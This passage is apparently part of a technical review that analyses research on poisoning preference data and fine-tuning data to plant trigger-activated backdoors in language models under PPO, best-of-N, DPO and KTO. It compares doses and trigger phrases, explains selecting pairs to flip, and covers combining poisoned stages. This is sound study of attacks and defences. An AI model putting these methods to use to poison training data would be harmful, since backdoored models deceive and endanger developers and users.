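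Sanderson and colleagues found a similar dependence in their PPO runs, where poisoning either stage alone failed and poisoning both succeeded. But a clean reward model protects the policy only if it doesn't reward the planted behavior. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the unaltered rewards favored the planted behavior, although a behavior planted with less SFT poison still failed to spread. The clean Stanford reward model gave higher scores to text by PaLM 2, which is a milder example of the same risk.

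Separation is also less reliable against an attacker who poisons only the comparisons. It works if the clean policy almost never produces the target behavior, which with 32 samples per prompt means in much less than 1% of samples. The experiments include no run with a clean SFT stage, so they don't show exactly how rare the behavior must be.

### Rounds as a second dose

The next table shows how many of the 24 attacks had passed each of three levels at each stage. The poisoned data and the reward models are the same in every row.

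| Stage | At least 10% of answers | At least 50% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Round 3 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

Additional rounds of retraining therefore increase the poison's effect, much as more poisoned data would. A study that stopped after one round would have reported 14 successes instead of 18, and one attack above 95% instead of nine. A poisoning threshold for best-of-N means little without the number of rounds and, in principle, the number of samples per prompt, which Baumgärtner and colleagues kept at 32.

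More rounds cannot make up for a reward model that fails to rank the behavior highly, because repeated selection amplifies whatever the reward model ranks highest and gradually removes the rest, including poison. Three of the negative attacks on the Stanford data ended with fewer mentions of the target than after SFT. In the Shell attack, the share of responses mentioning the target fell from 5.3% to 3.0%, a drop too large to be sampling error with about 2,100 test prompts.

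The same multiplicative pattern appears in theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyzes a platform that shows users several outputs, records which one they pick and retrains its model on the picks. A fraction φ of the users are malicious. When users choose from very many outputs, each round of retraining multiplies an output's frequency by a weighted average of two factors, one for honest users' preferences (weight 1 − φ) and one for malicious users' preferences (weight φ).

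Suppose 1% of users are malicious and favor a certain kind of output 100 to 1, while everyone else is indifferent. If that kind starts at 0.1% of outputs, its share grows to 0.19%, 0.35% and 0.60% over three rounds. The share nearly doubles at first, but it cannot gain more than one percentage point in a round because the attackers make only 1% of the choices.

The best-of-N attacks have no such limit. Once the poisoned comparisons have trained the reward model to favor the target, that model selects every answer in every round. This is why, with 1% of the pairs poisoned, praise of Pfizer in the Stanford runs could rise from 30% to 96% of answers in one round.

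Wei and Zhang also considered whether mixing real data into each round would protect the model. They proved that if the attackers' preferences correlate positively with those of honest users, the model's expected reward, by honest users' standards, stays above that of the real data. This guarantee no longer holds when the correlation is negative. An attack may still fail in that case, but a developer can't rely on real data alone to prevent it.

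Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test PPO, so their 1% poisoning rate does not contradict the 5% that the "SUDO" backdoor needed with PPO. Extra epochs of PPO may have a similar effect to extra rounds of selection, since both strengthened attacks without more poisoned data.

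## Training directly on poisoned comparisons with DPO

DPO should in principle need less poison than PPO because it trains directly on the attacker's preferred answers, but the experiments only partly support this. The 0.5% figure depends heavily on which pairs the attacker poisons, and a policy can learn to rank the attacker's answers first while seldom generating them.

### How one pair changes the policy

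One step of DPO training on a single pair moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β × sigmoid(−m) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here ∇ log π(chosen) is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer fastest, and m is the margin inside the DPO loss, which is β times the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one since training began. The part in front of the brackets is the pair's weight. Before training, the policy is identical to its starting model, so m is 0. Every pair, clean or poisoned, therefore starts with the same weight of β/2, as Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *DPOison-VL*. As training goes on, the weight shrinks toward zero for pairs the policy ranks as labeled and grows toward β for pairs it ranks the other way.

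For the earlier two-answer policy, PPO's push toward compliance was 25 times weaker when the policy complied 1% of the time than when it complied half the time. Under DPO, a poisoned pair that marks compliance as better starts with the same push on the log-odds at either rate. To go from 1% to 50% compliance, the log-odds must rise by 4.6. With β at 0.1, that rise produces a margin of only 0.46 and lowers the pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.49. The policy's behavior could therefore change long before it fits the poisoned pairs closely.

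Clean pairs act on the policy as directly as poisoned ones do. Sanderson and colleagues found that DPO on clean comparisons deactivated a backdoor that poisoned supervised fine-tuning had introduced.

### Random pairs and selected pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues adapted the "SUDO" attack to DPO. They used the same comparisons and trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

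At each dose, they poisoned either random pairs or pairs selected with a clean DPO model. To select pairs, they took those with the highest margin m under the clean model, where it most strongly agrees with the annotators, and swapped their labels.

GPT-4 rated the answers to 200 test prompts on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). These are the results for Llama 2:

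| Dose | Poisoned pairs (approx.) | Random, 2 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,126 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With random pairs, the scores at 0.5% and 1% are no higher than at 0.1%. After two epochs, the score is slightly higher at 4% and more clearly higher at 5%. Two epochs of DPO are the fairest comparison with PPO, which also needs two passes, one to train the reward model and one to train the policy. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that random poisoning takes about 4–5% of the data with either algorithm. They also got similar results from both algorithms with 10% of the data poisoned, but the algorithms could still differ in the lowest percentage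 that works. They tested nothing between 1% and 4%, so the true threshold for random pairs with DPO could be well below 4%, particularly after five epochs.

The headline figure of 0.5% comes from the last column. With selected pairs and five epochs, the score at 0.5% poison is 3.42, almost the same as with 4% of pairs poisoned at random. After two epochs it is 2.09, barely above the scores for random pairs. The drop from 5% for PPO to 0.5% for DPO therefore reflects careful selection and longer training as well as the change of algorithm, which seems to explain little of the drop in Llama 2.

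GPT-4's scores are noisy, and Pathmanathan and colleagues report no repeat runs. After five epochs with random pairs, for example, the 4% dose scored half a point higher than the 5% dose. Their second measure uses a clean reward model to score each policy's answers with and without the trigger. The table gives the average difference after five epochs. Higher numbers mean more harmful answers when the trigger is present.

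| Dose | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

By this measure, poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected pairs has a weaker effect than poisoning 4% at random in all three models. Poisoning 1% with selected pairs has about the same effect as poisoning 4% at random in Llama 2 and Gemma, and a stronger effect in Mistral. So selecting the pairs cuts the amount of poisoned data needed to roughly a quarter, whereas GPT-4's scores for Llama 2 suggested an eighth.

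### What selection adds

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that their selection works because swapping these labels maximizes the error in what the model would have learned from clean data. Gradient weights can't be the whole explanation, since every pair starts with the same weight, β/2. The content of the pairs probably matters too, because a clean model is likely to be most confident when one answer is plainly safer, and swapping those labels teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. In many other pairs, the two answers are about equally harmful, so a swap teaches little.

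A test of defenses fits this explanation. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Mistral on data that was 5% poisoned, then looked at the tenth of the data with the lowest loss. This tenth contained about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the researchers had selected those pairs by score, but the same filter worked poorly on poisoned pairs selected at random. The policy had evidently learned the pairs selected by score unusually well.

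More elaborate ways of selecting pairs didn't improve on the simple score. Choosing pairs by the direction of their gradients worked better than random selection but worse than the score. Spreading the poison evenly across clusters of similar prompts made little difference.

The best pairs to poison also vary between models, so the attacker's clean model should ideally start from the same base as the developer's. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, compared with 0.5% expected by chance, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use an open model to choose pairs for a closed one, but they did not test poisoning one model with pairs selected by another.

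Even an attack that carefully selects which pairs to poison may poison more than necessary. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) treat label flipping as an optimization problem and bound the minimum number of flips needed to steer a policy to a chosen target. They also show how to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack while preserving its effect. The reduction is largest when the reward model has few features compared with the number of pairs.

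### Epochs, β and attacks without a trigger

Longer training strengthened the attack, as it did with PPO. Lowering β also strengthened it when Pathmanathan and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 4% and 5% of the preference data poisoned. This is because the policy has to move further to reach a given margin when β is lower. For a margin of 1, the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one must change by 2 when β is 0.5 and by 10 when β is 0.1.

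Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. In Mistral, swapping the labels of 25% of the pairs (roughly 10,600), chosen by score, had about the same effect as swapping 50% (roughly 21,300) at random. The 50% figure matches the earlier calculation for random flips. Randomly chosen pairs with a trigger worked much better than pairs chosen by score without one.

### One dose, 22 models

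*PoisonBench* covers many more models, 22 in all, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its first attack tries to make a model mention a target. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the chosen answers in 3% of the full Anthropic dataset, about 4,800 pairs, to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. The attacker added the question "What do you think?" to those prompts as a trigger. The supervised fine-tuning data stayed clean, and DPO ran for one epoch. The success rate is the share of 8,552 test answers that mention the target when the trigger is present, minus the share for an unpoisoned model.

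The second attack aims to make answers worse in one respect. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The attacker takes pairs that differ in one of these qualities but are about equal overall, swaps their labels and adds the same trigger. The attacker poisons 5% of the pairs, or about 3,100. A reward model measures the drop in the targeted quality, on a scale where unpoisoned models score between about 40 and 75.

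The table shows eight of the models. The first five columns of results are success rates for inserting a name, and the last is the average drop across the four qualities.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average | Drop in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8% | 82.9% | 97.5% | 82.3% | 81.9% | 28.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.4% | 83.7% | 72.1% | 79.9% | 78.3% | 30.9 |
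| Llama-2-7B | 4.3% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6% | 86.1% | 14.3% | 64.1% | 42.5% | 29.1 |
| Mistral | 4.2% | 27.9% | 86.1% | 14.5% | 33.2% | 26.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1% | 2.1% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 24.0 |
| Phi-2 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 18.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 26.9 |

At the same dose, average success at inserting a name ranges from 0.67% in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.90% in Qwen-1.5-14B. Success doesn't rise or fall consistently with model size. In the Llama-2 family, the larger model is much more resistant, while in Qwen-2.5 success rises from 8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion, then drops to 54% at 32 billion. The name matters as much as the model. The same attack on Llama-2-7B succeeds 4% of the time with Tesla and 96% with Trump. Without repeat runs, we can't tell how much of this variation is due to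 chance.

Resistance to one attack also does not imply resistance to another. Yi-1.5-9B almost never inserted the names, and its rates for Tesla and Trump stayed below 10% even after five epochs of training. Yet the second attack lowered its helpfulness score of 60 by 49 points. Across all 22 models, the average drop in quality varied only from 13 to 33 points. One possible reason is that any model can easily write an unhelpful answer, whereas bringing up Tesla in an unrelated conversation is unusual.

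*PoisonBench* suggests that the attack's success may depend on how often a clean model already uses the name, but some of its own results count against this. Clean Mistral named Trump in 33 of the 8,552 answers and Starbucks in none, yet the attack worked far better for Starbucks. The attack can work for a name the clean model doesn't use because the poisoned pairs supply it.

The choice of trigger had an even larger effect in Llama-3-8B. These are the success rates for inserting Tesla, again with 3% poison:

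| Trigger added to the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| energy saving mode | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| take a nap | 84.5% | 95.6% |
| think | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| A row of dots | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| please | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| What do you think? | 5.6% | 64.8% |
| A smiley, typed as punctuation | 5.1% | 48.3% |

Trigger phrases that don't fit the rest of the prompt tend to work best. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because "think" is a common word but looks odd by itself at the end of a prompt. Changing the trigger made little difference in Rando and Tramèr's reward models, but all the strings they tried were conspicuous. Most of the *PoisonBench* results use "What do you think?", which blends in. A low success rate there may mean that the model failed to connect the behavior with that phrase, and the same model may be easy to poison with a stranger one.

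*PoisonBench* also repeats the second attack on Llama-2-7B with four alternatives to DPO, this time using the Anthropic data and targeting helpfulness and harmlessness. The average drop was 30.0 points with DPO, between 27.6 and 28.6 with three of the alternatives, and 22.7 with IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of pushing them further and further apart. One of those three, rDPO, is designed to correct for mislabeled pairs but offered almost no protection. It assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, but the attacker's false labels all come with the trigger.

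### What the log-linear relationship describes

For three of the models, *PoisonBench* varies the dose from 0.01% to 5% of the Anthropic data, or from about 16 pairs to 8,000. It fits the results with the equation

log f = a × r + b

where f is the share of answers that name the target when the trigger is present, r is the poisoning rate as a fraction, and the logarithm is natural. The equation makes f grow exponentially with the dose, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplies f by the same factor. R² measures the quality of the fit, with 1 for a perfect one. The next table compares the fitted values with the success rates from the main experiment, after adding back the clean model's small share.

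| Model and target | Factor per added point | R² | Fitted at 3% | Measured at 3% | Fitted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 2.6 | 0.99 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 1.8 | 0.89 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tesla | 4.2 | 0.97 | 4.5% | 5.7% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, Trump | 6.2 | 0.71 | 189% | 86.5% | 7,300% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Tesla | 4.7 | 0.97 | 6.5% | 64.9% | 140% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump | 6.2 | 0.98 | 71% | 83.3% | 2,700% |

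The equation works for Phi-2, whose success rates stay low. For the other two models it fails within the tested range, because a share of answers cannot exceed 100%. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, the fitted line passes 100% at a dose of about 2.7%. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the line is too low by a factor of ten at a dose of 3%, despite an R² of 0.97. The high R² values therefore don't justify using the equation to predict results at higher doses.

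Under the fitted equations, a dose of 0.1%, or about 160 pairs, raises the frequency of the target by 6% to 20% of its starting value. For a name that appears in 5 of 8,552 answers, that is at most one more mention. *PoisonBench* concludes from the fit that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behavior, but with these triggers the effect of such a small dose would be hard to notice. The fit still suggests that small doses have some effect, which matters for whether a true threshold exists.

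### Learning a ranking without writing the answer

An appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* gives the clearest evidence that a policy can learn poisoned comparisons without acting on them. The attack aims to make a model criticize AI whenever a prompt is about AI. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expresses a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gives similar information without that view. These pairs made up 10% of the data, on which Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B each trained for one epoch with DPO.

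| | Pythia, before | Pythia, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the chosen answer is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Answers to new AI prompts that criticize AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Qwen learned the ranking slightly better than Pythia but showed the behavior much less. The researchers suggest that DPO trains the relative preference between two answers, while supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the target answer.

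DPO can raise the measured preference for the attacker's answer while making the policy less likely to write it. Suppose training makes the attacker's answer 100 times less likely and the rejected answer 10^16 times less likely. For a 50-token answer, the second change only requires roughly halving the probability of each token. With β at 0.1, the margin is then 3.2 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.04. The measure that DPO trains on now gives a 96% probability that the attacker's answer is preferred, yet the policy writes that answer less often than before. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

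Ordinary DPO training can also make chosen answers less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers in its test set fell after training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. They disagree about the cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reviews several proposals, including pairs whose answers differ by only a few words, limited model capacity and the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Other answers in the dataset may also contribute. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step on one isolated pair raised the chosen answer's probability and lowered the rejected one's, as intended. In larger datasets, where many answers have related meanings, training on one answer also affected the others, which could reduce the probability of a chosen answer.

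Displacement could explain the results for Pythia and Qwen, especially if each chosen answer closely resembles its rejected counterpart. But the appendix reports only which answer was more probable, not whether training made the attacker's answers more or less likely. The rankings also come from training pairs, while the written answers respond to new prompts, so the policies may instead have failed to generalize. Testing the rankings on new pairs would separate these explanations. Each result comes from a single run.

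*PoisonBench* also tried inserting the names during supervised fine-tuning, which seems to close much of the gap between models. Average success rose from 3.6% to 86.4% in Phi-2, from 42.5% to 95.3% in Llama-3-8B and from 81.9% to 96.7% in Qwen-1.5-14B. Phi-2 could learn the behavior, so its resistance to poisoned DPO came more from the training method than from the model.

Hillel and colleagues found a similar gap when they simulated poisoned votes from users. Most of their experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They tried to teach a 7B model that an invented animal called a "wag" exists, using 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, the share of false choices rose from 5% to 65%. When it was asked an open-ended question about what a wag is, it still gave its original answer,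 even in runs with up to 5,000 examples and 40% poison. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

This gap arose partly because the attacker obtained the false answers using the coin-flip instruction described earlier, which appeared in the poisoned prompts but not in the test prompts. When the researchers instead put the question and the false answer directly into the training data, the model gave that answer to 93% of open questions. Behavior the model already knew also carried over better. After training on votes for code that skips a security check, the model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended tasks.

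Hillel and colleagues conclude from a multiple-choice test that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. The multiple-choice format limits what this result can show about dilution, because the false news appeared in open-ended answers only at much higher doses.

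They also repeated the "wag" experiment with DPO, again with 10% poisoned data. The false choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. They describe these results as comparable to KTO's, although KTO reached 65% in the multiple-choice test.

Small doses of poisoned data can change the written answers of a model trained with DPO when the question allows few possible answers. Jian and Yang studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and added poisoned pairs to 12,283 clean ones. One of their baseline attacks swaps the labels on pairs about the target images. With 2% poison, about 246 pairs, it made Qwen3-VL-2B identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 84% of new photographs and call red traffic lights green in 98.5%. Making the model call red cars blue was harder and succeeded only 64% of the time, even with 5% poison. These figures are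 averages over three runs, and the attack needed no trigger beyond the subject of the image.

Their own method keeps the labels correct and alters the images imperceptibly. Its success rates were similar, at 80%, 98% and 66.5%. Choosing which pairs to alter by their estimated influence instead of at random added only 6 to 7 points, much less than Pathmanathan and colleagues gained from selection.

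Both answers in these pairs came from the model itself, which already outputs "green" whenever its input includes a green light. If training makes "red" unlikely, few plausible answers remain, and "green" is the one the poisoned pairs favor. A question about AI has many answers that express no negative view, so making one of them unlikely still leaves the rest.

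## Poison in both the supervised and the preference stage

Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" attack, the PPO backdoor at 1% and the best-of-N attacks all used poisoned supervised fine-tuning data as well as poisoned comparisons. None of those studies varied the two amounts separately, so they can't show how much each contributed. Sanderson and colleagues varied them separately in Llama-3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

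Their SFT set has 24,500 examples: 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 4,500 harmful requests answered with refusals. To poison an example, they add the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." to a harmful request and replace the refusal with a harmful answer. They give the SFT poisoning rate as a share of the refusals only, so 2% means 90 examples, or 0.37% of the SFT data.

The comparisons are the harmless-base pairs from the "SUDO" experiments. Here the attacker adds the same sentence to randomly chosen prompts and swaps the labels. If the whole dataset was used, 2% is about 851 pairs, more than nine times as many examples as 2% in the SFT stage.

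To measure attack success, they gave each model up to 250 held-out harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and judged by hand whether it complied. They counted "I'm here to help with that request" as compliance, although it contains nothing harmful. A clean reward model provides a second measure, since it tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail. The test requests come from the same collection as the refusals in the SFT data. This probably makes poisoned SFT examples look more effective relative to poisoned comparisons than they would on other kinds of prompts.

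### Clean alignment after poisoned fine-tuning

When 2% of the SFT data was poisoned and there was no preference training, the models complied with more than 90% of triggered requests and almost no ordinary ones. One epoch of clean DPO or PPO then brought compliance with triggered requests close to zero. After clean DPO, Qwen3 1.7B complied with 0% of triggered requests even when 4% of its SFT data was poisoned.

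The clean comparisons don't contain the trigger, and PPO takes its prompts from the same data, so neither method trained the policy on a triggered prompt. The policy must have learned to refuse triggered requests as a side effect of training on ordinary ones.

Some other backdoors survive clean alignment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus so that a command-line agent would run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the script. By that measure, the attack on their 4B model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after clean DPO on Anthropic's comparisons and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt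 would produce these figures. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also cites the *Sleeper Agents* experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors that made a model write vulnerable code stayed active through PPO safety training.

Other results agree with Sanderson and colleagues. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), ordinary safety fine-tuning overwrote a jailbreak backdoor planted in pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 100 examples of simulated alignment data cut the success rate of a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

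One possible explanation is that clean alignment mainly removes behavior that its own data discourage. Harmlessness comparisons teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a jailbreak backdoor, but they contain little about running scripts or writing secure code. The studies also differ in model, training stage and amount of poison, so this is only a hypothesis. Still, the results for jailbreak backdoors are weak evidence that clean DPO or PPO would remove other kinds of poison.

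### Poisoned SFT followed by poisoned DPO

The next table shows the results that Sanderson and colleagues report for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO. The numbers of examples are approximate.

| SFT dose | DPO dose | Poisoned SFT examples | Poisoned pairs | Total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 90 | 212 | 302 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 22 | 425 | 447 | 100% |
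| 0 | 1.5% | 0 | 638 | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 851 | 851 | 100% |

Poisoning both stages can reduce the total amount of poison needed. Adding 22 poisoned SFT examples to 425 poisoned pairs worked at least as well as using 638 poisoned pairs alone, and success rose faster during training. The final difference was seven percentage points, or 18 answers out of 250, and without repeat runs it could be due to chance. Each SFT example also takes the attacker more work than a poisoned pair, because it requires writing a complete harmful answer instead of just swapping two labels.

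Sanderson and colleagues add the percentages from the two stages to get a total budget, which is misleading because the percentages have different denominators. By their count, the attack that reached 60.8% had a budget of 2.5% and the one that reached 100% had a budget of 1.5%, but the first attack used about a third fewer poisoned examples. Its result may be weaker only because it had half as many poisoned comparisons, so it doesn't show that the attacker divided the poison badly between the stages.

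Sanderson and colleagues also argue that each attack looks negligible when tested alone, which they call the "single-attacker illusion". That is true of the SFT attack after clean alignment, but the DPO attack reached 92.8% by itself at a 1.5% dose, which is a strong result for randomly chosen pairs. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, poisoning a random 1% of pairs had little effect on Llama 2 even after five epochs, and they tested nothing between 1% and 4%. Sanderson and colleagues trained for only one epoch, but they updated all of the model's weights, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a small set of added weights.

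They describe the effects of SFT and DPO poison as additive. The success rates aren't additive, since SFT poison alone contributes nothing after clean DPO, but the description makes more sense for log-odds. As explained earlier, a poisoned DPO pair initially pushes up the log-odds of compliance equally hard whether the policy complies often or almost never. If poisoned SFT has already raised those log-odds, poisoned DPO pushes them up from a higher starting point.

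Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy complies with 0.1% of triggered requests after clean SFT and 10% after lightly poisoned SFT. If poisoned DPO then raises the log-odds of compliance by 5, compliance rises to 13% in the first policy and 94% in the second. If clean DPO lowers the log-odds by 5, the second policy's compliance falls to 0.07%, which would usually appear as 0% in a test with 250 prompts. SFT poison can therefore have no visible effect after clean DPO and still make a large difference when the comparisons are poisoned too.

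### Why PPO needed both

With PPO, poisoning only the reward model's training data did not make the attack meaningfully successful, even at a poisoning rate of 5% (about 2,126 pairs). Poisoning only the SFT data also failed, because clean PPO removed the backdoor. Poisoning both datasets succeeded in the larger models.

The clearest results come from Llama-3 8B. A clean reward model scored its answers to triggered prompts as more harmful than its answers to ordinary prompts only when both the SFT and the preference data contained poison. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data, or about 22 examples, was enough to produce a clear difference. Higher SFT doses made the triggered answers more harmful.

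Sanderson and colleagues also plot success rates for combinations of the two doses. They caption the plot as Qwen3 1.7B but elsewhere call that model "entirely resistant" to the combined PPO attack. The plot shows the attack succeeding, so it probably comes from a larger model.

The attack needs both kinds of poison, which fits the earlier account of how PPO learns. Poisoned SFT teaches the policy to write harmful answers when the trigger appears. The policy then writes such answers during PPO, and the poisoned reward model scores them above refusals, so PPO makes them more likely, or at least stops the rest of the training from removing them.

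At a 5% dose, about 2,126 prompts per PPO epoch contain the trigger. A policy that complies with 0.1% of them after clean SFT generates about two harmful answers, while one that complies with 90% after poisoned SFT generates about 1,900. In the earlier two-answer sketch, if the harmful answer scores one point higher, the push toward compliance is 0.001 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. SFT poison therefore multiplies the effect of the poisoned reward model under PPO, whereas under DPO it mainly raises the compliance rate at which preference training starts.

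The KL penalty also helps the attack here instead of hindering it, because it keeps the policy close to an SFT model that already complies when the trigger is present. With the β of 0.3 used in these runs, the exact solution given earlier implies that a policy starting at 0.1% compliance reaches 50% only if the reward model scores the harmful answer about 2.1 points above the refusal. A policy starting at 90% stays above 50% unless the reward model favors refusal by more than 0.66 points. In the second case, the attacker may only need to weaken the reward model's preference for refusals, not reverse it.

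The best-of-N attacks similarly depended on the SFT stage, since every attack that started above 5.3% after SFT succeeded. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* found that clean rewards amplified a planted habit of consulting an outside tool. Qwen3-8B did not use the tool during the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but used it for almost every training prompt by step 300. This long delay and rapid rise would be expected if training pushes harder toward a behavior as it becomes more common. The reward came from the tool's correct answers, so the experiment supports this general mechanism but does not show how many poisoned comparisons an attack needs.

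The mechanism does not explain why Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to keep the backdoor through PPO. But the same model learned the backdoor from 2% poison with DPO, so it was large enough to represent the backdoor. Another possible explanation is that the PPO runs updated only a small set of added weights, while the DPO runs updated the whole model. If the poisoned reward model was also small, it may have learned the trigger poorly. One resistant model is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

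### Two triggers and three stages

The account above implies that SFT poison should help the PPO attack only if both datasets use the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues ran a relevant test on Llama-3 8B, simulating two uncoordinated attackers who poisoned different stages with different triggers. They poisoned 1% of the SFT data, or 45 examples.

When the second attacker poisoned 1% of the DPO data, answers to prompts with the DPO trigger averaged −5.23 on a clean reward model, compared with 1.14 for prompts without a trigger. The SFT trigger lowered the average only to 0.44. With both triggers, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone. When the second attacker instead poisoned 3% of the data used to train the reward model for PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none.

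Two attackers who independently poison the same PPO pipeline may therefore gain little from each other. The strong combined results come from runs with one shared trigger, which in practice requires a single attacker with access to both datasets or two attackers who coordinate. The weak PPO result could also be due to the lower reward-model dose, which was 3% rather than the 5% used in the main combined attack. Repeating the test with the same doses and a shared trigger would show whether the separate triggers or the lower dose caused the weak result.

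Sanderson and colleagues also tested a longer pipeline in which DPO comes between SFT and PPO, with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned in every run. When the SFT data were poisoned but the DPO data were clean, DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. When the DPO data were poisoned, the backdoor persisted into PPO, whether or not the SFT data were also poisoned. The pattern was the same in Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

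This weakens their claim that clean alignment only deactivates an SFT backdoor. They support it by noting that attack success rises sharply when the alignment data are poisoned too. But in the two-stage pipelines, poisoned alignment starts from the SFT model, where the backdoor is still active, so those runs test whether poison can preserve a backdoor. The three-stage pipeline tests whether poison can reactivate one, and it did not. Traces of the backdoor may remain in the weights, but if the policy almost never writes a harmful answer, PPO has few to reinforce.

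They leave out GRPO because a rule-based reward involves no preference labels that an attacker could poison. This reason does not apply when GRPO uses a learned reward model, as it did in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the rule-based version by poisoning about 200 training prompts instead of preference labels.

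### Is 5% in the reward model enough?

Poisoning only the reward model's training data failed at a 5% dose, but this conflicts less than it seems to with the backdoor that Rando and Tramèr found at the same dose. They also poisoned the SFT data in their main runs, so those runs correspond to the combined attack, which worked in both studies.

Rando and Tramèr state, without giving figures, that their attack also works with clean SFT data. The remaining conflict depends on this claim. If it is true at a 5% dose, something else must explain why the same dose failed in the later study.

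The clean part of the SFT data seems the most likely cause. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on about 4,500 plain refusals, which left almost no harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr instead trained on the answers that annotators had preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Those answers are less consistent, and the preferred answer to a harmful request is sometimes just the less harmful of two bad ones. A policy trained on them may be more likely to produce harmful answers by chance.

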